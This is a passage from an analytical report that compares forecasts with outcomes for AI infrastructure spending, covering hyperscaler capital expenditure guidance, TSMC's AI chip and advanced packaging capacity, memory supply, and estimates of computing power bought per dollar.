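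| 2023 | 34–37 | 30–33 | 27–30 (July), 27–29 (October) | 28.10 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 30–35 | 30–37 | 35–40 (April) | 39.23 | 1.17 |
| 2025 | – | 60–65 | 64–72 (April), 66–72 (July), 70–72 (October) | 72.22 | 1.16 |
| 2026 | – | 115–135 | 125–145 (April), 130–145 (July), 135–145 (October) | Due in early 2027 | – |

In its first release of the year, Meta (2024) added $2 billion to the top of its 2024 spending range, citing its "evolving understanding" of how much AI capacity it would need. In April, Meta (2024) raised the range again to speed up its AI plans. Spending that year was close to the top of the April range. In 2025, spending slightly exceeded the top of a range that Meta had narrowed only two months before the year ended.

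An overshoot of 16% or 17% is modest compared with the surprises in Nvidia's early results. Meta's larger surprises came from one year to the next. In April 2024 it said only that capex would continue to increase in 2025, without giving a figure. Nine months later, Meta (2025) published its first range for 2025, with a midpoint 59% above actual 2024 capex.

The plans for 2026 grew in the same way. In July 2025, Meta (2025) expected capex to rise by about $30 billion that year and by a similar amount in 2026, implying roughly $100 billion for 2026. By October, Meta (2025) expected the 2026 increase to be "notably larger". In January 2026, Meta (2026) forecast 2026 capex of $115 billion to $135 billion, and by October 2026 it had raised the range to $135 billion to $145 billion. The midpoint was then about 1.4 times what the company had implied 15 months earlier. As with Nvidia's revenue, the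 error was much larger for forecasts made more than a year ahead.

Meta's spending in the previous quarter helps explain why its first range for 2025 was so low. Meta spent $14.84 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or $59.4 billion at an annual rate. It could therefore nearly reach the range of $60 billion to $65 billion without raising its quarterly spending, even though that range was far above the 2024 total. A year earlier, the last quarter's annual rate of $31.6 billion already fell inside the range for 2024. A forecaster who looked only at annual totals would have taken both ranges as plans for large increases in spending.

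Less complete figures for Alphabet and Microsoft suggest that they also spent more than planned in 2025. In early 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $75 billion that year, an average of $18.75 billion a quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can’t keep up with cloud demand* (2025). The growth rate Fitzgerald reports for 2026 implies that Alphabet spent about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Spending often rises through the year, so this alone doesn't prove that Alphabet exceeded its plan. Microsoft more clearly exceeded its forecast, spending $34.9 billion in the same quarter after predicting about $30 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

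Analysts' forecasts for the hyperscalers as a group were further off than Meta's guidance. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied capex growth of roughly 20% for the year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Actual growth exceeded 50% both times, so the ratio of actual to forecast capex was at least about 1.25. On Vanguard's series, capex rose 56% to $241 billion in 2024 and 73% to $416 billion in 2025, which would make the ratios about 1.30 and 1.44.

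A separate forecast for 2025 gives a similar result. In February 2025, Fierce Network quoted Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research, who put expected 2025 capex for the same four companies at about $315 billion. That was 12% more than before the latest results, so the earlier figure was about $281 billion, 17% above Vanguard's total for 2024. If the four companies spent close to Vanguard's $416 billion, they spent about 1.48 times the earlier expectation and 1.32 times the revised one. Vanguard doesn't name its companies, but its 2024 total is within 4% of the $250 billion that Fitzgerald's figures imply for these four.

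Ferragu expected other analysts to keep raising their estimates, to $350 billion by the end of 2025. He was right about the direction, but even $350 billion was too low.

### The slowdown that analysts expected in 2026

By late 2025, analysts had underestimated hyperscalers' spending by a wide margin for two years running, and it was unclear whether they had adjusted. Goldman Sachs reported that hyperscalers spent $106 billion in the third quarter, 75% more than a year before. Analysts' consensus was that growth would slow to 49% in the fourth quarter and 25% by the end of 2026. Before the third-quarter results, they expected spending of $465 billion in 2026, only 10% above the companies' annualized third-quarter spending. After the results, they raised that estimate to $527 billion.

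Fitzgerald's figures, given below in billions of dollars, show what happened instead. Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' amounts.

| Company | January guidance for 2026 | July guidance | October guidance | Third-quarter spending | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 | +118% |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 | +114% |
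| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 | +80% |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | about 45 | about +30% |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | over 210 | +84% |

Most of the surprise came in January, when the four companies' plans added up to over $640 billion, at least 21% more than the consensus from a few weeks before. By October, the midpoint of their guidance was $730 billion, about 14% above the January total and 1.39 times the late-2025 consensus. That ratio is probably a little too high, because Goldman Sachs seems to measure capex more narrowly than Fitzgerald, whose numbers imply about $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025 instead of Goldman's $106 billion. Adjusting for the difference lowers the ratio to about 1.3, close to the analysts' error in 2024.

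The January total also includes Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, so the increase since then depends partly on that estimate. The combined midpoints of the other three companies' guidance rose 11%, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

Goldman Sachs itself had suggested in December 2025 that the consensus might be too low. It compared AI spending with earlier technology booms as a share of GDP, and found that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion. That would bring the total to $727 billion, almost exactly what the companies were planning by October. The match was partly luck, since Goldman had given an upper estimate and not a prediction. Still, Kahneman and Tversky's external approach led to a higher forecast here because past investment booms suggested more spending, although the same approach suggests longer delays when applied to construction projects.

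Growth in the third quarter was uneven. Amazon and Alphabet each spent more than twice as much as a year earlier, while Microsoft's spending grew by about 30%, close to the rate analysts had expected for the whole group by the end of the year. Microsoft's spending also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Microsoft (2026) reported that it fell to $31.9 billion in the quarter to March 2026, which the company attributed to normal variation in construction and to when leases began.

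The year is also not over. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it needs to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter to land within its guidance range. That would be 41% to 70% more than it spent in the third quarter. A year earlier, it needed an increase of only 3% to 13%. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter and needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth. Either company could miss its guidance just because some equipment arrives in January instead of December.

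Amazon could just as easily exceed its guidance. Subtracting the other companies' spending from Fitzgerald's nine-month total of $515 billion leaves roughly $180 billion for Amazon. Its guidance of about $220 billion would then allow only $40 billion for the fourth quarter, half of what it spent in the third. Leases may explain some of the gap, because Fitzgerald counts them and Amazon's guidance does not. If they don't explain most of it, Amazon will have to cut its spending sharply or exceed the guidance it repeated in October.

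### Why the revisions ran one way

Analysts seem to have assumed each time that growth was about to return to normal. They expected about 20% for 2024, 20% again for 2025, and a slowdown to 25% by the end of 2026. In February 2025, the research firm Dell'Oro Group predicted that worldwide data-center capex would grow 21% a year and pass $1 trillion by 2029, Fierce Network reported. Goldman Sachs now estimates that investment in AI alone will reach $1 trillion in 2026. The analysts' assumption was understandable, because capex had been flat as recently as 2023 and no company can double its budget indefinitely. But growth kept speeding up, so their forecasts were too low each year.

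Analysts also wait for companies to move first. In July 2026, Meta raised the midpoint of its capex range for the year by 1.9%, from $135 billion to $137.5 billion. Analysts then raised their own forecasts of Meta's capex for the year by 1.9%, according to S&P Global (2026). If analysts keep doing this, the next big change in the consensus will be an increase in January and February 2027, when the companies publish their first figures for the year.

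As in earlier forecasts, the consensus in Vanguard's series has spending growing quickly at first, by roughly 40% to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and then hardly at all through 2030. Goldman Sachs's strategists think the 2027 consensus is probably too low. Kress's figure of $1.3 trillion for the top five companies is also higher, although Nvidia has an obvious interest in a high number.

One reason Meta exceeded its own guidance may be that a company includes only spending it has already approved. A first range set in January would leave out whatever the company approves in March. In October 2025, Meta said it was still working through its capacity plans for 2026 and that its computing needs had grown since the previous quarter.

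Meta's ranges fit this explanation well. In both 2025 and 2026, the company raised the top of its range once, in April, then raised only the bottom in July and October. That pattern would make sense if the bottom represents firm commitments and the top represents what Meta thinks it could manage to spend. If this explanation is right, Meta's first range for 2027 will again be too low, the largest increase will come in April, and the top of the range will be a better forecast than the midpoint. Spending in 2026 would also end up near $145 billion. Reaching that total would require a steep rise in the fourth quarter, so that quarter's spending will be a useful test of the explanation.

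However, companies can spend less than they have approved. Meta cancelled data centers in 2022 that it had already approved, and its 2023 spending came in below the range it gave that February. A company whose spending plan includes only approved projects will tend to raise the plan while it is approving more projects and lower it once it starts cancelling them.

Unfilled orders gave the cloud companies a reason to keep raising their spending plans. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in early 2025 that the company had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2025, "We know we're behind," and in April 2026 the company still reported more demand than it could serve. By June 2026 Microsoft had $678 billion of products and services under contract but not yet delivered, 84% more than a year earlier.

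That backlog is weaker evidence than it looks. Excluding OpenAI, it grew by only 25%, about as fast as Microsoft's cloud revenue, so most of the extra growth came from one customer that depends on outside funding. Only about 30% of the total is due within a year. Unfilled orders also can't fully explain the spending increases, because Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising and has raised its budget as readily as the companies that sell cloud services.

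If orders drive the increases, a company should keep raising its guidance for as long as its backlog grows faster than its capacity, and stop soon after new orders slow. A cut caused by late deliveries, like Microsoft's in October 2026, would move the unspent money into the next year and raise the first guidance for 2027, without indicating weaker demand.

All four companies, including Meta, face pressure from competitors. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg justified the higher spending by saying, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting." A company that fears falling behind its rivals will see their budgets as a reason to raise its own, even when its shareholders object. Meta's shares fell sharply after that report, but three months later it announced a still larger budget.

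Keeping up has become much more expensive since then. Free cash flow is the money left after a company pays its running costs and its capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $62 billion a year later, and it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. Meta's was already close to zero in the second quarter of 2026, when the company reported free cash flow of $784 million and $24.9 billion of new long-term debt (Meta, 2026). In 2027 the companies will increasingly need lenders to agree before they can raise their budgets, whereas in 2024 they could pay for increases out of profits. Their balance sheets would still let them borrow for years.

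If competition is the main force, the first budgets for 2027 should rise together, including at companies whose investors are unhappy. Early remarks fit this prediction. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft's slower growth in the third quarter fits less well, since a company racing its rivals would presumably try to match them. Competition could also spread a reversal quickly, because a company that raised its budget to keep up has less reason to maintain it once the others stop raising theirs.

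## TSMC's raised outlook and how chip output expanded

Larger budgets buy more chips only if manufacturers can make them. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and almost every company that designs such chips is its customer, so its sales depend little on which designer sells the most. Its forecasts for AI chips were mostly too low between 2023 and 2025, though one forecast, for 2025 alone, was too high. Its output also grew faster than one would expect, given that a chip factory (a fab) takes years to build.

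### Why TSMC's forecasts carry different information

A buyer can cut its budget fairly quickly, as Meta did in 2022 when it cancelled data centers, but TSMC has to commit to a fab years before it sells anything made there, and it loses money if the fab sits idle. TSMC also pays for the building and machines itself. Its capex of $40.9 billion in 2025 took more than half of its operating cash flow.

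In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. When an analyst asked chief executive C.C. Wei whether the demand for AI was real, he replied, "I'm also very nervous about it," and said that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei had spent three or four months questioning TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and had checked the cloud companies' finances.

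TSMC also discounts its customers' demand forecasts. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that every customer tells the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two rival chip designers may each expect to win the same order from a cloud company, so adding their forecasts together counts the order twice. Wei said TSMC also checks how far customers' data centers have progressed, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October 2026, TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply at US sites, according to *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language transcript of that month's call published by 张.

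TSMC, which has tens of billions of dollars at stake, therefore already applies something like a schedule discount to its forecasts. When a forecast turns out too low, the discount may have been too large.

But TSMC also builds some caution into its forecasts. Wei described the company's past projections as conservative, and the newsletter Stock Market Nerd's *Taiwan Semi Q4 2024 Earnings Review* says that TSMC loves to underpromise and overdeliver. As with Nvidia's guidance, that caution accounts for part of each surprise.

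When customers want more chips than TSMC can make, its sales forecast depends mainly on its own expected output and prices. If TSMC raises the forecast, it has probably found more capacity. How many chips customers would have bought with unlimited supply remains unknown.

### The forecasts for AI chips

In July 2023, two months after Nvidia's surprising guidance, TSMC lowered its sales outlook for the year from a low-to-mid single-digit percentage decline to a decline of about 10%. Wei told analysts that almost every market except AI was weak, and that AI was too small to make up for the rest. Server AI processors provided about 6% of revenue, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2023 Q2 Earnings Conference Full Transcript* (2023). TSMC expected these sales to grow by close to 50% a year for five years and reach a "low teens percent" of revenue, as quoted in Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*.

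Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said on the call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" over AI, and that TSMC could not predict whether demand would keep growing or flatten in 2024 (TSMC, 2023, transcript). The company's model assumed that AI processors would make up a certain percentage of all data-center processors, but Liu acknowledged that TSMC had not yet fitted it to real data.

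AI chips reached the forecast share of TSMC's revenue three or four years early. They provided about 15% of revenue in 2024, Taipei Times (2025) reported, and TrendForce put that revenue at three times the 2023 amount. By then TSMC was using a narrower definition. According to Dolphin Research, the 2023 figure included general-purpose processors (CPUs) that ran AI tasks, while the new one covered only AI graphics chips, custom AI chips and controllers for high-bandwidth memory.

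TSMC doesn't publish AI sales in dollars, but they can be estimated from the percentages it reports. Its revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and its reported growth rates imply about $90 billion in 2024 and $69 billion in 2023. Six percent of 2023 revenue is $4.1 billion, which would grow to $9.3 billion by 2025 at 50% a year. TSMC said that AI accelerators, its name for the narrower group, made up a "high-teens" percentage of 2025 revenue. At 18%, that is about $22 billion, or 2.4 times the $9.3 billion forecast. Counterpoint Research counted the five years from 2022 to 2027, which adds a year of growth to the 2025 forecast and lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

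TSMC's forecast for 2025 alone was too high. In January 2025, Wei expected AI accelerator revenue to double that year, from about $13.5 billion to $27 billion, or 22% of the year's revenue. It actually grew about 63% to $22 billion, roughly 0.8 times the forecast. "High-teens" is vague, but even at 19% of revenue, TSMC would have fallen about 14% short. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by a similar 68% over nearly the same period, so the shortfall doesn't look like a rounding artifact. Export limits on chips for China probably contributed, and the shortage of packaging capacity may have too.

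The miss did not make TSMC more cautious about later years. The table gives its multi-year forecasts.

| Call | AI share of revenue at the time | Forecast growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | About 6%, including CPUs | Close to 50% a year for five years |
| January 2025 | About 15% in 2024 | Mid-40s % a year, 2024 to 2029 |
| October 2025 | – | Mid-40s % a year, perhaps higher |
| January 2026 | High teens in 2025 | Mid-to-high 50s % a year, 2024 to 2029 |
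| July 2026 | – | "Stronger" than in January, no figure |

Culpium's *TSMC Earnings Show AI Is Lifting All Boats* gives the January 2025 rate as 45%. Wei kept that rate in October despite the limits on sales to China, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Unfazed by NVIDIA GPU Curbs in China* (2025).

Raising the annual growth rate from 45% to about 57% increases the forecast for AI revenue in 2029 by 49%. At 45%, revenue would reach 1.45⁵, or 6.4 times its 2024 level, and at 57% it would reach 9.5 times. From a base of $13.5 billion, the 2029 forecast rises from about $86 billion to $129 billion. The doubling time falls from 22 months to 18.

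Little of this increase came from actual sales. If AI sales had grown 63% in 2025 and then 45% a year as before, the five-year average would have been between 48% and 49%. The rest of the increase concerns 2026 to 2029, when sales would have to grow about 55% a year to reach the new figure. The raised outlook shows that TSMC raised its expectations and was willing to spend accordingly, but the growth it predicts for those years hasn't happened yet.

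### The forecasts for total sales

TSMC has also raised its forecasts for its total sales. The table shows growth in US dollars. The ratio compares the year's revenue with the revenue the first forecast implied.

| Year | First forecast | Later forecasts | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 23% | – | 30% | 1.06 |
| 2025 | About 25% | About 30% (July), mid-30s % (October) | 35.9% | 1.09 |
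| 2026 | Close to 30% | Above 30% (April), slightly above 40% (July), about 44% (October) | Due in January 2027 | 1.11 if the October forecast holds |

Stock Market Nerd gives the first forecast for 2024. SemiWiki, quoting the January 2025 call, gives the 2024 outcome and the first forecast for 2025. Bloomberg reported the two increases in 2025 in *TSMC Raises 2025 Outlook in a Big Boost for AI Demand Hopes* (2025) and *TSMC Raises Outlook in Vote of Confidence for AI ‘Megatrend’* (2025).

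These annual surprises have grown each year, while Nvidia's quarterly beats shrank. TSMC's quarterly surprises are small, with revenue between 1.5% and 3.3% above the midpoint of its guidance in the first three quarters of 2026. TSMC knows its orders for the coming quarter and has little spare capacity for late ones, so a large surprise within three months is unlikely.

Total sales are only loose evidence about AI chips. AI accelerators accounted for roughly a quarter of TSMC's growth in 2025, about $8.5 billion out of $32 billion. TSMC's broader high-performance computing category, which grew 48%, includes networking chips and server CPUs, many of which also go into AI data centers, but it includes laptop processors too. In 2025 TSMC beat its forecast for total sales but missed its forecast for AI accelerators, so a forecaster who relied on total sales would have wrongly concluded that accelerators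 had also beaten their forecast.

In January 2026, TSMC also raised its forecast of annual total revenue growth between 2024 and 2029 from about 20% to about 25%. That adds about $50 billion to its implied 2029 revenue, and the higher forecast for AI accelerators accounts for $42 billion of the increase.

### Wafers from fabs that were already standing

Wei said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. On that schedule, a fab that TSMC began building in May 2023 would reach full production between mid-2026 and mid-2028. Yet TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators rose almost fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

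TSMC could do this because it had idle machines when the boom began. In early 2023, phone and PC makers were working through unsold stock and ordering fewer chips. TSMC's first-quarter sales fell 4.8% from a year earlier, and its guidance implied a 14.6% fall in the second, according to SemiAnalysis. On its April call, TSMC (2023) reported that its gross margin had fallen 5.9 percentage points in one quarter, mainly because it was using less of its capacity. In July, Wei said TSMC had no problem supplying the wafers for AI chips.

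AI chips were also a small enough part of TSMC's business that the capacity freed by the 2023 slump seems to have roughly matched what the first full year of the boom required. TSMC's revenue fell by about 10% in 2023, or nearly $8 billion, and its AI accelerator revenue rose by about $9 billion in 2024. The comparison is rough, since AI revenue includes some packaging and other customers also came back in 2024.

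TSMC's capital spending supports this explanation. The company spent $101 billion on capex from 2023 to 2025, including $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, which leaves $30.3 billion for 2023. Capex therefore fell slightly in 2024, the year AI accelerator revenue tripled. TSMC had bought the machines for the first wave of AI wafers in earlier years, when it expected general growth in phones and computing.

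A second source of extra capacity was machines that can make more than one generation of chips. Chip generations are named in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes. TSMC deliberately uses many of the same tools for its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes. In 2023 it was using some 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips, and in October 2026 it was still converting more. It has also raised the output of existing lines. Wei put the gain from using AI in TSMC's fabs at 1% or 2%, which costs almost nothing but adds little capacity.

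At its May 2026 symposium, TSMC gave a physical measure of how much demand had grown. It projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. That is 82% a year. The July 2023 forecast of 50% annual growth would have produced only a fivefold rise over four years, and it was a forecast of revenue, which should grow faster than wafers when prices rise. (Part of the 11-fold figure was still a projection in May, and demand can exceed what TSMC manages to supply.)

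By 2026 the spare capacity was gone. Cloud companies told Wei in January that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and should be dealt with before other shortages. TSMC also could no longer count on weak smartphone demand to free up capacity. Smartphone chips brought in about $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $5.2 billion in the same quarter of 2023.

TSMC responded in April 2026 by announcing three more 3-nanometer fabs, although it doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its planned size. It expected production to start in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half of that year, and in Japan in 2028. In October it moved the Arizona date to the third quarter of 2027 and added another fab in Taiwan for the first half of 2028. By then, it had almost 20 fabs under construction.

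These dates also show that TSMC's earlier caution reduced the capacity it has now. In July 2023 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expected capex to begin to level off, and it did for the next year. Fabs that TSMC could have started then would be coming into production now.

TSMC still pays for most of the expansion. In July 2026 it raised that year's capex budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Nvidia's $390 billion of purchase commitments gives its suppliers some assurance that the chips will sell, but it doesn't provide the money to build now. Wei said TSMC, unlike Nvidia, had no plans to finance the companies that buy from TSMC's customers.

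### Why packaging could expand sooner

The first shortage was in TSMC's advanced packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, which connects them with fine wiring. It then mounts the assembly on a base that plugs into the rest of the computer. The wiring is still much coarser than the circuits inside the processor, so a packaging line can use older and cheaper equipment than an advanced fab.

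In 2023 Liu said that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' CoWoS needs, and that demand had tripled within a year, according to a Nikkei report quoted by TechPowerUp. In July 2023 TSMC promised to double CoWoS capacity in 2024, which was too soon to wait for a new fab.

New packaging plants are cheaper than advanced fabs but not necessarily quick to build. AnandTech's *TSMC* (2023) reported that TSMC planned to spend nearly $2.9 billion on one rumored to open in 2027. By comparison, TSMC's additional $100 billion for Arizona, announced in July 2026, will pay for "four or more" fabs of both kinds, or up to $25 billion each. If the rumored date was right, the packaging plant would take about as long as an advanced fab. The doubling in 2024 therefore probably came from installing more equipment in buildings TSMC already had.

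TSMC has said little about which buildings those were, but on its calls in 2026 it described reclaiming space from old production lines. Taiwanese media had reported that it would convert some of them to advanced packaging. Asked about this in January, Wei confirmed that TSMC was reducing production on 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, which are older, smaller sizes than the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, but he did not say what would replace it. In April, TSMC said it would wind down one 6-inch fab and one 8-inch fab and use the space to support "leading-edge applications".

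Other companies can also do some of the packaging. It is a separate step at the end of production, so a customer can buy a wafer from TSMC and have another firm package it. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether TSMC feared EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology, Wei welcomed it. TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, and its customers can use more of them if other firms have room to package them. Wei would presumably have been less welcoming if TSMC's own packaging lines were idle.

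TSMC also paid for the packaging expansion from its own budget. Packaging used to take 10% of capex or less, which was at most about $3 billion in 2023. For 2026, TSMC has set aside 10% to 20% of a much larger total for packaging, testing and mask-making, or between $6 billion and $13 billion. Customers' desire for a reliable supply gave TSMC a reason to spend. When asked in 2023 whether TSMC would charge more for CoWoS, Wei said customers cared most about an assured supply.

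Adding packaging lines doesn't raise the number of finished processors in proportion, because the packages are getting bigger. The industry measures packages in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimeters. TSMC's largest package in mass production covers 5.5 reticles, and the company plans one of 14 reticles for 2028. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for at most 14 packages of the current size and five of the planned size, though the wafer's round edge wastes some of that space. Each larger package also holds more processors and memory, so the computing power from each wafer falls less than these counts suggest.

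### Memory taken from phones and PCs

Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could expand quickly for much the same reason as wafer production, because the factories already existed. HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, the type of memory that phones and computers use as working memory, so a manufacturer can make more of it by diverting production lines and materials from ordinary DRAM. Stacking the chips and connecting them vertically requires separate equipment.

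Early in the boom, TrendForce estimated that HBM supply, measured in bits, would grow 260% in 2024. Manufacturers could not have built enough new factories for that in a year. Even on a line that is ready, HBM takes more than two quarters to produce.

Buyers carried more of the risk for memory than for wafers because their HBM orders were mostly binding. This made it safer for a manufacturer to supply less to its longstanding customers, since it knew who would buy the HBM before deciding how much ordinary DRAM production to give up.

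Converting production lines moves the shortage to other products. Longport reports that memory makers prioritized HBM and that consumer electronics companies had to raise their prices. It cites a forecast from the investment bank Macquarie that smartphone sales would fall 11.6% in 2026. In April 2026, Wei said the PC and phone markets were somewhat softer because of memory prices, although expensive phones, which use more of TSMC's advanced chips, were still selling well.

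Forecasters underestimated this effect on the whole memory market. According to Bajarin, a late 2023 forecast put 2024 memory revenue at roughly $130 billion, and actual sales were $165 billion, or 1.27 times the forecast. Higher prices accounted for part of the difference. By July 2026 Wei was joking that he envied one memory company's 86% gross margin. A margin that high suggests buyers were competing for a limited supply, and revenue at such prices is a poor measure of how many more chips the industry made.

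Memory now also competes with processors for TSMC's wafers. Each HBM stack sits on a base chip that controls it, and TSMC lists these base chips among the products that need its 3-nanometer process. A memory maker that adds DRAM capacity may still have to wait for base chips from TSMC.

### What forecasters expected of CoWoS

The clearest surprise in physical capacity was in CoWoS. An August 2023 forecast in Bajarin's archive put the whole industry's capacity at about 15,000 wafers per month, rising to 20,000 to 25,000 in late 2024 and 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025. By January 2025, another model in the same archive projected that TSMC alone would exceed 80,000 by the fourth quarter of that year, 2.7 to 3.2 times the earlier industry-wide forecast for 2025.

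The second number is also a forecast, and it isn't directly comparable to the first. It covers only TSMC, while the first covers the whole industry, which makes the gap look too small. But it is also for the last quarter of 2025 rather than the full year, which makes the gap look too large, since capacity was rising fast. The higher figure wasn't the common view that month. Investors were worried about rumors that Nvidia had cut its CoWoS orders, which Wei dismissed.

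TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but other figures help to place the outcome:

- At the May 2026 symposium, TSMC said capacity would grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Starting from 15,000 wafers per month in August 2023, steady growth of 80% gives about 60,000 at the end of 2025. Growth may not have been steady, and the last part of the period is still a projection.
- Advanced packaging brought in about 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, an increase of at least 70% in dollars. If TSMC doubled capacity to 30,000 in 2024 as promised, and output grew in line with revenue, the average for 2025 was about 51,000. This revenue includes other kinds of packaging, and prices may have changed.
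- Nvidia's reported bookings for 2026 work out at about 67,000 to 71,000 CoWoS wafers a month. That is more than twice what the 2023 forecast gave the entire industry for 2025. TSMC could hardly plan to supply it, along with its other customers, if it had entered the year with 30,000.

These estimates suggest that capacity in 2025 was about twice the August 2023 forecast, but they are too rough to confirm or rule out 80,000 by the end of the year. A ratio of about 2 is therefore the safer figure to use when judging compute forecasts from this case, and it still implies a far larger error than TSMC made in forecasting its total sales.

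The same forecasters thought CoWoS was unlikely to limit production after 2024. TSMC had been nearly as optimistic. In July 2023 it expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024, and that September Liu expected it to last another year and a half. Supply then grew about twice as much as the forecast had allowed for, but the shortage continued, so demand must have exceeded expectations by even more than supply did.

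In July 2026 Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In October, 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei still saw a large gap between what customers wanted and what TSMC could supply. TSMC was adding capacity while customers kept raising their orders, and Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow. TSMC's first estimate of when the shortage would ease had passed almost two years earlier.

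## How much of the extra spending was extra computing power

Nvidia's revenue, the hyperscalers' capex and TSMC's sales are all in dollars, but compute forecasters need to know how much computing power those dollars bought. From 2023 to 2025, each dollar spent on Nvidia's AI chips bought more computing power every year, so computing power grew faster than revenue. By 2026, rising prices accounted for a larger share of the increases in spending forecasts.

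### Why revenue and computing power diverge

Two identities connect them:

- Spending = number of chips × price per chip
- Computing power = number of chips × performance per chip

Computing power equals spending times performance per dollar, which is a chip's performance divided by its price. To turn a spending forecast into a compute forecast, a forecaster has to assume a value for performance per dollar, which can also be wrong.

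Suppose a forecaster expects customers to buy one million H100s at $25,000 each:

| | Chips | Price | Revenue | H100-equivalents | Revenue ratio | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,000,000 | $25,000 | $25.0 billion | 1,000,000 | – | – |
| Higher price | 1,000,000 | $32,500 | $32.5 billion | 1,000,000 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Better chip | 750,000 | $37,000 | $27.8 billion | 1,900,000 | 1.11 | 1.90 |

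In the second row, the seller charges 30% more, so revenue beats the forecast by 30%, but customers get no extra computing power. In the third row, customers switch to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that costs about $37,000 and has 2.53 times the H100's rated speed. They buy a quarter fewer chips than the forecaster expected but get 90% more computing power.

Nvidia's sales in 2025 looked more like the third row. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold 15% fewer AI processors in the third quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024, but that customers spent 39% more on them in total and got 92% more computing power. The H20, a slow chip for the Chinese market that US export rules blocked in April 2025, accounts for the whole fall. The number of other chips sold rose 15%.

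Google's AI processors, called TPUs, changed in a similar way a year later. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

### How Epoch AI estimates the computing power sold

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, but it reports its revenue from AI processors and servers (compute revenue) separately from networking. Epoch AI starts from that figure, subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate the number of chips, and multiplies that number by the model's rated speed relative to the H100.

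Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $37,000 a chip, that is about 300,000 chips, or about 750,000 H100-equivalents at 2.53 each.

The prices are the weakest input. Nvidia does not seem to have published a list price for a flagship AI product since 2020, so Epoch AI relies on press reports and analysts. For the H100 in 2023 it uses a range of $27,000 to $35,000, and the low price gives 30% more chips than the high price for the same revenue. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts add revenue but no computing power. In one breakdown, an eight-chip H100 server cost 38% more than its chips alone. Most customers bought their servers from other companies, however, so Epoch AI accounts for Nvidia's server sales by widening its price ranges.

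Epoch AI estimates the number of Google TPUs by dividing estimated spending on them, based largely on Broadcom's revenue, by a price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on a company statement about volumes, and for Huawei on other analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

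The chip counts depend on assumed prices, so they aren't independent evidence of how much of Nvidia's growth came from higher prices. Huang provided a partial check in late 2025, when he said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million. For Blackwell, as noted earlier, the model's estimate is about 15% below Huang's count. Errors of that size matter little when revenue grows tenfold, but they could hide a 10% price increase in a particular year.

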